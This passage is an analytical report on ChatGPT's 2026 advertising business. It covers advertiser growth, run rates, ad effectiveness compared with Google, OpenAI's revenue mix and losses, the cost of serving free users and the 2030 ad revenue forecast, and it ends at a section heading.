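If each of the roughly 600 advertisers in March had committed the early minimum of $200,000, OpenAI would have had $120 million in commitments, but the pilot probably earned about $6 million in its first six weeks. Either many advertisers had joined on easier terms, or OpenAI was showing far fewer ads than advertisers had offered to buy.

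### Who sells the ads, and to how many advertisers

OpenAI still sells ads through its sales staff and partners, as well as through Ads Manager. The agency partners include Dentsu, Omnicom, Publicis and WPP, and the technology partners include Adobe and Criteo. By late August, OpenAI had more than 50 technology and measurement partners. They can help with budgets, bids and artwork, but OpenAI's system decides where every ad appears.

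In September Amazon began selling ChatGPT ads in a US pilot (Adams, 2026, *Amazon pilots ad services in ChatGPT*). Advertisers buy them through Amazon DSP, software that many already use to buy ads across the web. OpenAI also connected its ads to Shopify, which hosts online shops, and HubSpot, which makes software for managing customers. These connections probably matter most for small firms, because they can advertise from a tool they already use.

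| Date in 2026 | Advertisers | Countries with ads |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | More than 600 | 1 |
| Late August | 20,000 | More than 40 |
| 24 September | No figure | 63 |
| 7 October | 60,000 | No figure |
| 21 October | More than 100,000 | 89 |

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* gives a total of 89 countries for October. Some reports give 83, a number that comes from The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. This looks like a mistake, because the same article gives 63 for September, and adding 26 makes 89. The September count matches the list that Rijo (2026) dated to the 24th in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*.

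The European launch explains most of the sudden jump in August. On 18 August, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced that ads would start in 31 European countries the following week, raising the total from nine markets to 40. By 31 August, the European ads had run for about a week at most, so nearly all of the $1 billion run rate came from the first nine countries.

OpenAI wrote in October that over 100,000 advertisers "have run campaigns" since launch. This is a running total, which can only rise and would include advertisers that tried ChatGPT once and never returned. The Information made a stronger claim, reporting that more than 100,000 advertisers "now use" the platform. MediaPost's *You're Not Hallucinating, ChatGPT Advertisers Jumped 67% In Just 14 Days* (2026) calculated that at the October pace the total would pass a million in less than a year. It may, but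 the number of advertisers still active and paying would be much more useful.

Average spending per advertiser fell as the number of advertisers rose. Dividing the annual run rate by the number of advertisers gives about $167,000 each in March and $50,000 in August. The same calculation with the $2 billion pre-holiday run rate and October's 100,000 advertisers gives $20,000, though the average for active advertisers must be higher. A drop was to be expected after OpenAI removed the minimum spend and let small firms in. Having more small advertisers also makes the business less dependent on a few hundred large brands.

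### How many ads it takes to earn $1 billion

The table shows how many ad impressions or clicks OpenAI needs each day to earn $2.7 million, the daily equivalent of a $1 billion annual run rate, and how many it would need for the $2 billion rate it reported before the holidays.

| Price | Needed per day at $1 billion | Needed per day at $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $25 CPM | 110 million showings | 219 million showings |
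| $35 CPM | 78 million showings | 157 million showings |
| $60 CPM | 46 million showings | 91 million showings |
| $3 CPC | 0.9 million clicks | 1.8 million clicks |
| $5 CPC | 0.5 million clicks | 1.1 million clicks |

The click prices are more current than the CPMs, which date from the spring, since OpenAI still recommended them in November. But OpenAI recommends $3 to $5 as a maximum bid, so advertisers may pay less. At $1.50 per click, OpenAI would need 1.8 million clicks a day to reach the $1 billion annual rate.

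If one showing in 200 leads to a click, 0.9 million clicks take about 183 million showings, compared with about 91 million if one in 100 does. At the lower rate, a $3 click earns OpenAI $15 per thousand showings, which is less than any CPM in the table. Better matching increases revenue per showing by raising the click rate.

Robertson reports in *OpenAI ad pilot surpasses $100M run rate within weeks of launch* that about 85% of eligible US users could receive ads in March, but fewer than one in five saw one on a given day. If a third of ChatGPT's 1 billion weekly users in August lived in the nine countries where ads were established, and the March shares applied to all of them, about 280 million people could have received ads and at most 57 million would have seen one on a given day. For OpenAI to reach the $1 billion rate, each of those 57 million would need to see about two ads a day at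 a $25 CPM, or slightly less than one at $60.

That is few ads for a service that can show one after each answer, so the August figure is plausible judged by volume alone. The one-third share is a guess, but even if it were half as large, four ads a day would be enough. The requirement looks even lower by November. If four-fifths of the 1.2 billion weekly users lived in the 89 countries with ads, the same method gives about 163 million people seeing ads daily, and each would need to see 1.3 ads a day to bring in $2 billion at a $25 CPM.

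The March shares come from a pilot with about 600 advertisers, so the current shares may well be higher. If they are, OpenAI has even more ad space to sell, and its ad revenue depends mainly on what advertisers will pay for that space.

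## Whether the ads work for advertisers

Repeat spending is better evidence than total ad revenue that ChatGPT ads work, because advertisers usually stop paying for ads that lose them money. Total revenue includes spending by first-time advertisers, and businesses will try almost any new advertising medium once. If 20,000 new advertisers tried ChatGPT ads each month, spent $4,200 each and didn't return, OpenAI would have an annual run rate of about $1 billion until it ran out of new advertisers.

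Much of the early money was for trials. Digiday reported that OpenAI's sales staff told buyers in the pilot to use innovation budgets, which companies set aside for tests that need not pay off immediately. Besides sales, some buyers wanted the advantage of being early, which fades once other advertisers join. Mindgruve (2026), an agency in the pilot, wrote that results "lagged the hype" but valued getting months of data before most other advertisers. Robert Tadros, who runs the agency Impressive, said the upside was "in being first, not being efficient", according to AdNews' *Advertisers say ChatGPT Ads have closed the measurement gap* (2026).

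### Credited sales and incremental sales

Advertisers often judge a campaign by its return on ad spend, which is the sales credited to the ads divided by what the ads cost. If a shop spends $100,000 on ads and the platform credits them with $300,000 of sales, the return is 3, usually written "3x".

Some of those customers would have bought anyway. To measure this, the shop can randomly choose an equally large group of similar people and show them no ads. If that group buys $240,000 of the same goods, the ads produced only $60,000 in additional, or incremental, sales, which is 60 cents per dollar of advertising.

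Suppose the shop keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods. On $300,000 of sales it keeps $120,000, so the campaign seems to have made $20,000 after the cost of the ads. But the ads really added only $60,000 of sales, of which the shop keeps $24,000, so it lost $76,000 on the campaign.

### OpenAI's success stories

OpenAI gave two examples of success in its August announcement. An online retailer got a 3x return over 28 days, and a technology partner reported that more than 80% of its traffic from ChatGPT ads came from new customers.

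The retailer's return is the same as the imaginary shop's, so the retailer could also have lost money. Even if the ads caused every sale, it needed to have a third of its sales revenue left after paying for the goods to break even. OpenAI did not give the retailer's margin, the retailer's spending or the sales to a comparison group. It also chose this example from tens of thousands of advertisers, and some of them would probably get a 3x return even if most were losing money.

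The partner's 80% figure is a bit more encouraging, because new customers are less likely than regulars to have bought anyway. But it measures traffic rather than sales, and a new customer might have found the shop through Google anyway. It would also help to know the share of new customers that the partner's other ads bring in. If that is also 80%, ChatGPT is no better than those ads at reaching new customers.

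OpenAI's *Stream turns developer questions into qualified pipeline* gives a third, more detailed example. Stream, which sells chat and video software to app developers, ran similar campaigns on ChatGPT and other channels between 5 June and 5 August, spending about $10,000 on each test group. ChatGPT returned about 2x, the best result of the test. More than 70% of its clicks became website visits, compared with under 10% on the other channels.

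This test has a comparison, but it is with other ads rather than no ads. Fewer than one in ten clicks on the other channels produced a visit, probably because of accidental clicks or faulty tracking, so those channels may have been easy to beat. A 2x return on $10,000 is also only $20,000 of sales, which could come from a couple of business software contracts.

### What agencies found

In late August, agencies described much worse results, some of them in posts on LinkedIn. MediaPost's *Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing* covered two of the tests below, those by Choice OMG and Cleverly. The figures for GrowthLine, another agency, come from Localogy's *ChatGPT Ads: High Potential, Low Performance* (2026). Those for SE Ranking, a search marketing firm, come from another MediaPost article.

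| Advertiser | Clicks | Click-through rate | Price per click | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice OMG | 60 | 0.6% | About $7 | No buyers |
| Cleverly | 57 | No figure | No figure | No conversions |
| GrowthLine's client work | 314 | 0.7% | $8.12 | One sales lead |
| SE Ranking | 1,263 | 1.3% | No figure | Very few sign-ups |

The two smallest tests prove little. If one click in a hundred normally leads to a sale, a campaign with 60 clicks will produce no sales more than half the time. Choice OMG spent only $415. SE Ranking's result is harder to dismiss because the company ran 48 ads in four countries for two weeks before deciding not to continue.

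SE Ranking had a plausible explanation. Its ideal customers are heavy users of AI, who often pay for a ChatGPT plan without ads. The same problem could affect Cleverly, which finds sales leads for businesses. Marketing firms that post on LinkedIn may therefore be an unusually disappointed group, and a shoe shop could do better. (Stream also sells to technical people, though, and was happy.)

Poor matching may have contributed. SE Ranking ran 50,006 commercial prompts in the US and found that about 14% of the ads were unrelated to the topic. In a few categories, such as relationships, more than half were off topic.

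Some agencies also doubted OpenAI's click counts. OpenAI reported 57 clicks for Cleverly, while Google Analytics, which counts visits to a website, recorded fewer than 20. Nicholas Verity, Cleverly's chief executive, suspected that OpenAI was counting some people twice. Visitors who leave before the page loads, or who block tracking, can also cause a gap. But Daniel Johnson, founder of another firm, saw mismatches in both directions, which early departures alone cannot explain. If only one in three $7 clicks brings a visitor, the advertiser pays $21 per visitor.

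Click-through rates have been low by the standards of search ads. In March, one client of Adthena, a firm that tracks search advertising, had a rate of 0.91%, against a Google benchmark of 6.4% in the same sector, according to Campaign Asia's *'Still finding its feet'*. *ChatGPT Ad CTR Topped 1% In 4 Markets, Not In The U.S* (Southern, 2026) used data from a panel of users and reported that by September the rate was above 1% in four countries but not in the US. When advertisers pay by the click, a low rate mostly hurts OpenAI, which earns nothing from ads that aren't clicked. Those advertisers need to know how many of the people who click go on to buy.

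### The comparison with Google

The best evidence on purchases comes from Maximilian Kaiser of the Vienna University of Economics and Business and Christian Schulze of the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management. They used website data from online shops up to 22 August 2026. Their comparison of paid ads covers 387 websites, of which 102 had complete revenue data. Frankfurt School of Finance & Management's *ChatGPT advertising delivers more than six times less value for money* (2026) gives the main results:

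| | ChatGPT ads | Google search ads |
|---|---|---|
| Visits that led to a purchase | 0.37% | 1.17% |
| Revenue per visit | $0.89 | $2.45 |
| Revenue per dollar of advertising | $0.52 | $3.40 |

Dividing revenue per visit by the purchase rate gives an average order of about $240 from ChatGPT ads and $210 from Google's. Buyers spent similar amounts, so the gap in revenue per visit comes from the far lower purchase rate among visitors from ChatGPT ads.

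The return per dollar in the last row of the table is less certain than the other figures because the researchers relied on publicly reported prices for ChatGPT ads. *ChatGPT Ads Vs. Google Search Ads* (Southern, 2026) calls it an estimate. The 52 cents matches a price of $1.72 per click, which the largest publicly known account paid, according to *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026). Many advertisers pay more. *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads, Advertisers Still Don't Know* (Osmundson, 2026) found prices from $3 to $22. At $3 a click, $0.89 of revenue per visit is a return of only 30 cents on the dollar. A ChatGPT click would have to cost about 26 cents to match Google's return.

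A widely repeated result is that 82% of the 102 advertisers with complete revenue data recorded no purchases from their ChatGPT ads. This is partly because the trials were small. At a purchase rate of 0.37%, 82% of advertisers would record no purchases if each received about 54 visits. At Google's purchase rate, about half would still sell nothing with the same number of visits. Only about 18 of the advertisers sold anything through the ChatGPT ads, so the average of $0.89 could change a lot with more data.

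### What the comparison leaves out

The revenue figures for both companies count sales credited to the ads, so they do not show how much revenue the ads added. Google's may be too high, since people who have already chosen a shop often type its name into Google and click its ad. ChatGPT's may be too low because someone who notices a shop in ChatGPT and later searches for it by name will appear in the data as Google's customer.

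Hila Gil-Dotan, chief marketing officer of Natural Intelligence, which owns the comparison site BestMoney, wants advertisers to measure "lift, not last click" (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT ads drive over 1% of BestMoney owner's finance conversions*). Lift means the additional sales that ads generate.

Advertisers have some reason to expect ChatGPT ads to bring them sales they would not otherwise make. PYMNTS's *83% of ChatGPT Ad Triggers Don't Exist in Traditional Search* reports that the research firm Similarweb found that 83% of the queries that triggered ChatGPT ads would not have triggered a Google Shopping ad. Google Shopping shows only product listings, however, so some of those queries could still have triggered a text ad on Google. In the data behind Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads*, over 40% of ad impressions went to people who were still learning about a subject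 or asking for advice. Ads that reach people this early may win customers whom search ads would miss, but they may also reach many people who never buy anything.

A lack of interest in shopping among ChatGPT users probably doesn't fully explain the weak results. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, an academic study of unpaid links, found that visitors from ChatGPT bought at a higher rate than visitors from paid social media ads, but at a lower rate than visitors from other traditional channels. Schulze also says that ChatGPT's unpaid recommendations perform "substantially better" than its ads.

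Shops may be paying for visitors they used to get free. Kaiser and Schulze compared the European Union, where ChatGPT ads had not started, with countries where they had, and estimated that ads reduced unpaid visits from ChatGPT to shops by 6% to 8%. Their estimate covers 1,898 shops as a group, so it doesn't show whether the lost visits would have gone to the advertisers themselves or to their competitors.

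None of these campaigns or studies randomly withheld ads from some users, so the incremental return on ChatGPT ads remains unknown. A few large experiments that did this would provide better evidence than many more case studies.

### Changes since the early tests

OpenAI responded to the critics mainly by changing the product. AdNews described OpenAI's measurement tools and pay-per-click bidding as an effort to address advertisers' concerns. Choice OMG's test ran in June, SE Ranking's ran before Ads Manager offered conversion data, and the Kaiser and Schulze data ends in August, only weeks after OpenAI launched conversion campaigns. Advertisers may well be getting better results now than those studies found. However, the new tools mostly improve the count of sales credited to ads. To measure how many sales the ads caused, an advertiser still needs a comparison group that sees no ads.

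Natural Intelligence is the best-documented repeat buyer. BestMoney accounted for 13.56% of the ads in SE Ranking's August study, and in November Gil-Dotan said that ChatGPT ads brought in more than 1% of the company's finance conversions. A company that tracks its results this closely presumably finds the ads worth buying. Still, that is a small share for such a heavy buyer. The fact that a single advertiser could take about one in seven ads also suggests that few others were bidding hard for the same conversations, which is a little worrying for OpenAI.

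### Why Amazon buys the ads

Amazon is a repeat buyer too. It advertised on ChatGPT around its Prime Day sale, ran few ads for the next few months and returned in November to promote Black Friday deals, according to *Amazon is buying ChatGPT ads while blocking OpenAI crawlers* (Scanlon, 2026).

Amazon can earn from a ChatGPT click both by selling the shopper something and by showing the shopper sponsored listings, which brands pay for. Forecasts put Amazon's US revenue from search ads at $40.57 billion this year. Amazon can therefore afford to pay more for a click than a shop that earns money only from its goods, so its return to ChatGPT is weak evidence that the ads would be profitable for an ordinary retailer. The arrangement is less attractive for brands. Arielle Feger, an analyst at eMarketer, warned that a brand could win a recommendation in ChatGPT and then have to pay Amazon to compete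 for the same customer.

Amazon probably blocks crawlers to protect its income from sponsored listings. If ChatGPT could read Amazon's prices and reviews directly, shoppers could choose a product before reaching Amazon, and those listings would be worth less. Amazon seems to want ChatGPT's users without helping ChatGPT become a better place to shop. The block works only partly, since ChatGPT gets Amazon's deals from other websites and links to Amazon's search results.

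### Signs of lasting demand

Renewal would be the clearest sign that advertisers are satisfied. OpenAI could publish the share of one quarter's advertisers who advertised again in the next. Four of seven advertising executives told Digiday that they were spending more because more ads were appearing. That is mildly encouraging, but it shows only that buyers could finally spend their budgets, not that they renewed them after seeing the results.

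Average spending per advertiser falls as small firms join, so tracking the same firms over time is a better measure. If the firms that joined in May spend more in February 2027 than they did in September, both months outside the holiday season, they have probably found the ads profitable.

If the price per click holds steady as OpenAI shows more ads, demand is growing as fast as supply. Selling twice as many clicks at half the price would leave revenue unchanged. Lower prices would keep more advertisers, but OpenAI would need to sell far more clicks. A $1 billion annual run rate would take more than 10 million clicks a day at 26 cents each, the price that would match Google's return, compared with 0.9 million at $3.

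## How far ads diversify OpenAI's revenue, and what they cost

ChatGPT ads probably brought in $200 million to $250 million of OpenAI's $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A revenue source that small can still help a company if it stays steady when the others fall, or if it pays for something the company would otherwise fund at a loss.

### Revenue, losses and cash in 2026

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating loss | Operating loss |
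|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | No figure | No figure |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion | $12.3 billion |
| Third | $10 billion | $10.9 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Fourth (expected) | Nearly $13 billion | No figure | No figure |

The adjusted losses come from investor documents that the Wall Street Journal saw, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). These losses exclude employees' pay in shares, which came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same reporting. Adding it gives the $13.5 billion in the last column, so the different losses that newspapers printed for that quarter are consistent. The second-quarter loss of $12.3 billion, which SiliconANGLE reported, presumably includes share pay too. On that basis, OpenAI lost $1.84 for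 every dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.35 in the third. The total loss still rose because revenue grew faster than the loss per dollar fell.

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Cash burn is the amount by which a company's cash spending exceeds its cash income. It differs from the operating loss because paying staff in shares uses no cash, while buying equipment uses cash long before the full cost appears in the loss.

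*OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of that article, reports that OpenAI burned $8 billion in 2025 and in February expected to burn $25 billion in 2026. The expected total for 2026 is now $45 billion. OpenAI used only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so the other three must average almost $14 billion each. Most of the money goes on computing contracts and hardware, including OpenAI's own AI chip and a consumer device. OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, but it had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, so it is not about to run out.

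Ads barely affect these totals. The $0.7 billion to $0.9 billion that they will probably earn in 2026 would cover about a week of cash burn at $45 billion a year.

### Was the outlook $50 billion or $70 billion?

The accounting for partner sales may not fully explain the gap between the $70 billion and $50 billion figures reported in the autumn. When the Financial Times reported the lower figure in October, Bloomberg wrote that OpenAI still expected $70 billion. Рождественская (2026), in a short item titled *FT* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, cited both figures and described the $50 billion as the first nine months' results extended to a full year. That cannot be right, because OpenAI's revenue for those nine months was $22.4 billion, which would extend to about $30 billion.

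The $50 billion was the run rate at the end of September, while Bloomberg's article was about the run rate OpenAI expected by the end of December. Bloomberg's version is consistent with the shortfall of about 20% against internal expectations that Forlini cites. If OpenAI planned to grow from $50 billion to $70 billion over those three months at a steady percentage rate, it should have reached about $62.6 billion by the end of November. Its run rate was still roughly $50 billion then, which is 20% lower.

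Neither number is revenue for 2026, which OpenAI expects to be about $35 billion.

### Advertising's share

Ads made up 2.5% of OpenAI's revenue run rate in August ($1 billion of $40 billion) and 4% before the holidays ($2 billion of $50 billion). These shares depend on the accuracy of the run rates. If the $40 billion included partners' money, the August share was nearer 3.5%. Using the Cyber Monday figure of $3 billion for ads would give 6%, but that compares an exceptional shopping day for ads with an ordinary period for everything else.

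An estimate based on recognized revenue is lower and more reliable. Ads will probably make up 2% to 2.6% of OpenAI's 2026 revenue, since they only started in February.

Ads' share of revenue rose from 2.5% to 4% partly because the rest of the company stopped growing in the autumn. If OpenAI had reached the $62.6 billion in revenue implied by its plan, ads would have made up 3.2%.

### Business customers and consumers

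OpenAI lists four pillars, but its executives usually divide revenue into two parts, enterprise and consumer. The API presumably belongs to enterprise, since the two parts account for all the revenue. 孙 (2026) counts ads as consumer revenue in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*.

The balance between consumer and enterprise revenue shifted quickly in 2026. In August Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told shareholders that consumers had provided 60% of revenue at the start of the year, but that enterprise revenue had since overtaken consumer revenue. She had earlier expected the two to be level only at the end of the year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on 4 November that business customers brought in most of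 the revenue. Six days later, Friar said revenue was evenly split.

These statements are easier to reconcile than they look. Friar also said that enterprise had doubled from the second quarter to the third and consumer had grown 20%. If E is enterprise revenue in the second quarter, in billions of dollars, then:

2E + 1.2 × (6.7 − E) = 10

This gives E = 2.45, so enterprise revenue rose from about $2.45 billion to $4.9 billion, or 49% of the third quarter's total. Because it was growing faster than consumer revenue, its share would have been below half in July and above half in September, so Friar's description fits the quarter as a whole and Brockman's fits the end of it. The calculation is approximate, since OpenAI told Forlini that it was the enterprise run rate that had doubled, but the result is very close to Friar's split.

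Adding the earlier estimates for ads shows where the growth came from:

| Revenue line | Second quarter | Third quarter | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise, including the API | $2.45 billion | $4.9 billion | $2.45 billion |
| Consumer, excluding ads | $4.17 billion | $4.88 billion | $0.71 billion |
| Ads | $0.08 billion | $0.22 billion | $0.14 billion |

Enterprise accounted for about three-quarters of the increase in revenue and ads for about 4%. Ads mattered more on the consumer side, where they made up roughly a sixth of the growth.

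The same pattern appeared in July, when OpenAI's total run rate rose 20% in a month and its enterprise run rate rose 32%, according to 杨 in *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%*. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* credited the strong quarter to newer models and enterprise products. Bloomberg, which Dina cites, also credited aggressive price cuts and AI agents, but neither explanation includes ads.

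### How many revenue lines does OpenAI effectively have?

A simple way to measure concentration is to square each line's share of revenue, add the squares and divide 1 by the total. A company with four equal lines scores 4, while one with a dominant line and three tiny ones scores slightly more than 1.

| Period | Enterprise | Consumer, excluding ads | Ads | Effective lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
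| Start of 2026 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 1.9 |
| Third quarter | 49% | 49% | 2% | 2.1 |
| Before the holidays | 48% | 48% | 4% | 2.2 |

The last row assumes that enterprise and subscription revenue were still equal in November. Without ads, OpenAI would score 2.0 in both later periods, so ads raise the score by between 0.1 and 0.2.

That is a small gain, but at least as big as the rise from 1.9 to 2.0 when enterprise revenue caught up with consumer revenue. Ads would need to make up about 12% of revenue, or roughly $6 billion out of $50 billion, to bring the score to 2.5 with the other two lines still equal.

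The score depends heavily on what counts as a separate line of revenue. If enterprise subscriptions and the API each had 24% of revenue, listing them separately, as OpenAI did in August, would raise its score from 2.2 to 2.9 without any new customers. The count of "four pillars" comes partly from this kind of division. Some Enterprise customers now pay by the token at API prices, so the two-way split that OpenAI gives investors is probably more accurate.

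### Would the lines fall together?

Concentration measures only size. Two lines of equal size give little protection if the same event hurts both.

Ads diversify OpenAI's revenue in one respect, since advertisers pay for them from marketing budgets. Companies pay for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, from their software budgets, and individuals pay for Plus themselves. More than 100,000 advertisers have now run campaigns, and many of them may never have bought anything else from OpenAI.

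But ads and consumer subscriptions both depend on people using ChatGPT. If a fifth of its users left for Google's Gemini, OpenAI would lose some advertising revenue as well as subscriptions, so it would lose more than if it had no ads.

As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose that enterprise and subscription revenue each vary around their expected level with a standard deviation of 20% a year, and that ads, a young and seasonal business, vary by 40%. If enterprise and subscription revenue are equal in size and move independently, their total has a standard deviation of 14.1%. Adding ads at 4% of revenue lowers this to 13.7% if ads are independent of the other two, but raises it to 14.8% if ads rise and fall in step with subscriptions. So at their current size, ads could make OpenAI's revenue steadier or less steady, but by less than a percentage point either way.

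OpenAI's run rate was flat for two months in the autumn, which a Wall Street Journal report, cited by Forlini, blamed at least partly on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, a new model. Over the same two months, the run rate for ads probably rose from about $1.3 billion to $2 billion, which is limited evidence that ad revenue can grow even when a new model is poorly received. That makes sense, because the complaints came from early testers, including one who compared the model with a rival's for coding, and someone asking ChatGPT about running shoes is unlikely to care about those complaints.

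This is encouraging for OpenAI but not very strong evidence. Ads were spreading to new countries and heading into the holiday season, so they would probably have grown whatever happened to the models. The increase was also only $0.7 billion, which could be within the rounding error of "roughly $50 billion". A better test would be a quarter in which ChatGPT lost users after ads had finished expanding.

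In a recession, companies would probably cut their spending on marketing and software together. Some subscribers might switch from Plus to Go or Free, which show ads, but OpenAI would earn far less from showing them ads than it lost in subscription fees.

### Do ads replace subscriptions or encourage them?

Ads can change how many people pay for ChatGPT. Some users upgrade to Plus to avoid them, while others stay on Free or Go because ad revenue lets OpenAI offer more on those plans. OpenAI launched Go in the US the same day it announced the ad test, so it is hard to separate the effect of ads on subscriptions from the effect of a cheaper plan.

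Even a small effect could outweigh the ads themselves. OpenAI (2026) put ChatGPT's audience at more than one billion weekly users in August, so the $1 billion run rate was about $1 per user per year. With $2 billion and 1.2 billion users, it was about $1.70 before the holidays. (The figure is higher where ads are established. If a third of users lived in the first nine countries in August, it was about $3 there.)

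At $1.70 per user, ads bring in $1,700 a year from a thousand users, about as much as seven US Plus subscriptions at $240 a year. OpenAI's revenue gain would therefore roughly double if ads also led seven more users in every thousand to subscribe to Plus, and disappear if a better ad-funded free service kept seven from subscribing.

Overall, people do not appear to be abandoning paid plans. 孙 reported that ChatGPT gained about 22 million paying users and 200 million free ones in the third quarter. By the end of the quarter, nearly 100 million people were paying, or 8.5% of weekly users, a slightly higher share than three months earlier. Upgrades therefore did not collapse, but without ads the share might have risen faster or fallen. New image tools and Go's low price could have affected it more than ads did.

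OpenAI could measure how ads affect upgrades to paid plans by hiding ads from a random group of free users for six months and comparing their upgrade rate with that of users who see ads. It may well have done this already, given the size of the business. The result would be more useful to investors than the number of advertisers.

Based on those user numbers, subscriptions also matter much more than ads. At $1.70 each, the 200 million new free users would bring in $340 million a year from ads. If all 22 million new subscribers had taken Go at its Indian launch price of about $4.40 a month, they would bring in about $1.2 billion a year.

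### What a free user costs

OpenAI's main public argument for ads is that they help pay for free access, so the relevant comparison for the $1.70 is the cost of serving a free user. The company-wide revenue, loss and cash figures above do not separate out that cost. OpenAI's API prices are a rough guide to it, because outside developers pay them for the same kind of work.

A short exchange with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 0.035 cents at API prices on GPT-6 Luna, the small model. A longer request, with 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, costs 0.2 cents. Long requests are common because the model usually has to process the earlier messages in a conversation again each time the user writes.

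An ad sold at $25 per thousand showings earns 2.5 cents per showing, which would pay for about 71 short answers or 12 long ones. But a short answer on GPT-6 Astra costs 3.5 cents, more than one showing earns.

$1.70 pays for about 13 short answers a day from Luna for a year, or two long ones a day. So ads may already cover the computing cost of a user who asks a few quick questions a day, but probably not that of a student who works through long documents every evening. The choice of model matters most. An Astra answer costs a hundred times as much as a Luna answer, so sending one message in a hundred to Astra would roughly double the bill.

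The estimate could be wrong in either direction. API prices normally include a profit margin, which would make OpenAI's own cost lower. But free users also create images and upload files, and the calculation leaves out staff and model training. With 1.1 billion free users each making three requests a day, a year of answers from Luna would cost about $0.4 billion if all were short and $2.4 billion if all were long. The $2 billion run rate for ads falls within that range.

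To sell ads, OpenAI has to pay sales staff, review the ads and run the language model that interprets conversations to find a match. If that model costs as much to run as Luna, and reads 1,000 tokens and writes 50 each time, each reading costs 0.0125 cents. Twenty readings for every ad shown would use up a tenth of the 2.5 cents. The remaining margin is healthy only if the cost of the free answer is not counted.

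How much ads help OpenAI's finances depends largely on how it counts the cost of serving free users. OpenAI served hundreds of millions of them before it had any ads, and it would presumably keep serving many of them without ads, because some later subscribe or bring ChatGPT to work. On that view, nearly all the ad revenue reduces the company's losses. If OpenAI instead treats Free as an advertising business that has to cover its own costs, the business is probably close to breaking even on computing and losing money after other costs.

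### The case for ads and the case against

OpenAI told Forlini that ads are part of an "increasingly diversified business" and are "scaling rapidly". Its stronger arguments are that ads earn revenue from the more than 90% of users who pay nothing and bring in small firms that had no reason to deal with OpenAI before.

Those firms may go on to buy other OpenAI products. According to 金融界, on 10 November OpenAI began testing a feature called Businesses, which lets a company manage its ChatGPT profile, add prices and stock levels, and see how often people view the profile. Friar said that OpenAI's products for small and medium-sized companies grew more in the third quarter than in the previous six quarters combined (杨, 2026, *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*). It is unclear whether she was including ads, and the earlier growth may have been tiny. Still, a shop that starts with a $30 daily ad budget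 could plausibly end up paying for ChatGPT Business too.

Ads supplied only about 4% of the third quarter's increase in revenue, so Landymore (2026) gives them too much credit in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, which argues that the increase came partly from betraying a promise about ads. Altman had called ads a last resort, which is not quite a promise. A better-supported criticism is that OpenAI took on the controversy of advertising for revenue that has hardly changed its finances. Even if the whole $2 billion annual run rate were profit, it would offset less than 4% of an operating loss running at $13.5 billion a quarter.

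OpenAI's decisions also suggest that ads are not its priority. It hired Dali Rajic as chief revenue officer to expand sales to large companies, put more resources into Codex and dropped a video app. Friar expects distribution deals with cloud providers to be a major source of growth in 2027, after seeing how well they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic, which mocked ChatGPT's ads in Super Bowl commercials, had revenue of almost $17 billion in the third quarter and an operating loss of $567 million. Given those results, investors may prefer a company with one or two lines of business that nearly cover their costs to one with four that don't.

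The critics are right about 2026, but ads are less than a year old and should not be judged only on their current share of revenue. OpenAI expects its other revenue to grow quickly too. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* that the company forecasts total revenue of about $105 billion in 2027, three times this year's. Ads would have to bring in $4.2 billion that year to keep a 4% share, and about $13 billion to reach 12%.

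## Whether the 2030 advertising forecast is plausible

In spring 2026 OpenAI told investors to expect $11 billion from ads in 2027. If total revenue also reaches the $105 billion the company now forecasts for that year, ads would make up about a tenth of it, compared with 2% to 2.6% in 2026. OpenAI forecast $100 billion from ads for 2030.

Axios first reported the forecast on 9 April in *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI’s $102B Advertising Forecast, Nebius’ AI Acquisition Talks, Meta’s New AI Model* (2026) gave a slightly higher figure later that day.

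| Year | OpenAI's forecast for ads | Multiple of the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $2.5 billion | |
| 2027 | $11 billion | 4.4 |
| 2028 | $25 billion | 2.3 |
| 2029 | $53 billion | 2.1 |
| 2030 | $100 billion | 1.9 |

OpenAI assumed its products would have 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030. It also expected total revenue of $284 billion that year, according to The Information, so ads would supply more than a third of its sales.

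The five yearly figures add up to $191.5 billion. In December 2025, The Information's *Inside OpenAI’s Ads Push & Potential $100B in Funding* (2025) reported that OpenAI expected $110 billion through 2030 from users who don't pay, which presumably included shopping revenue as well as ads. OpenAI seems to have raised its expectations by about three-quarters based on a pilot of two months at most.

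Some of the forecast's apparent outside support is probably OpenAI's own projections attributed to other firms. PPC Land (2026) credits Barclays with a projection of $2.4 billion in 2026 and $102 billion in 2030. Digiday's *Why OpenAI's ad business is still a work in progress* credits Enders Analysis with projections of $25 billion, $53 billion and $102 billion for the last three years of the forecast. These figures match OpenAI's too closely to count as independent estimates.

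### A fourteenfold increase in 2027

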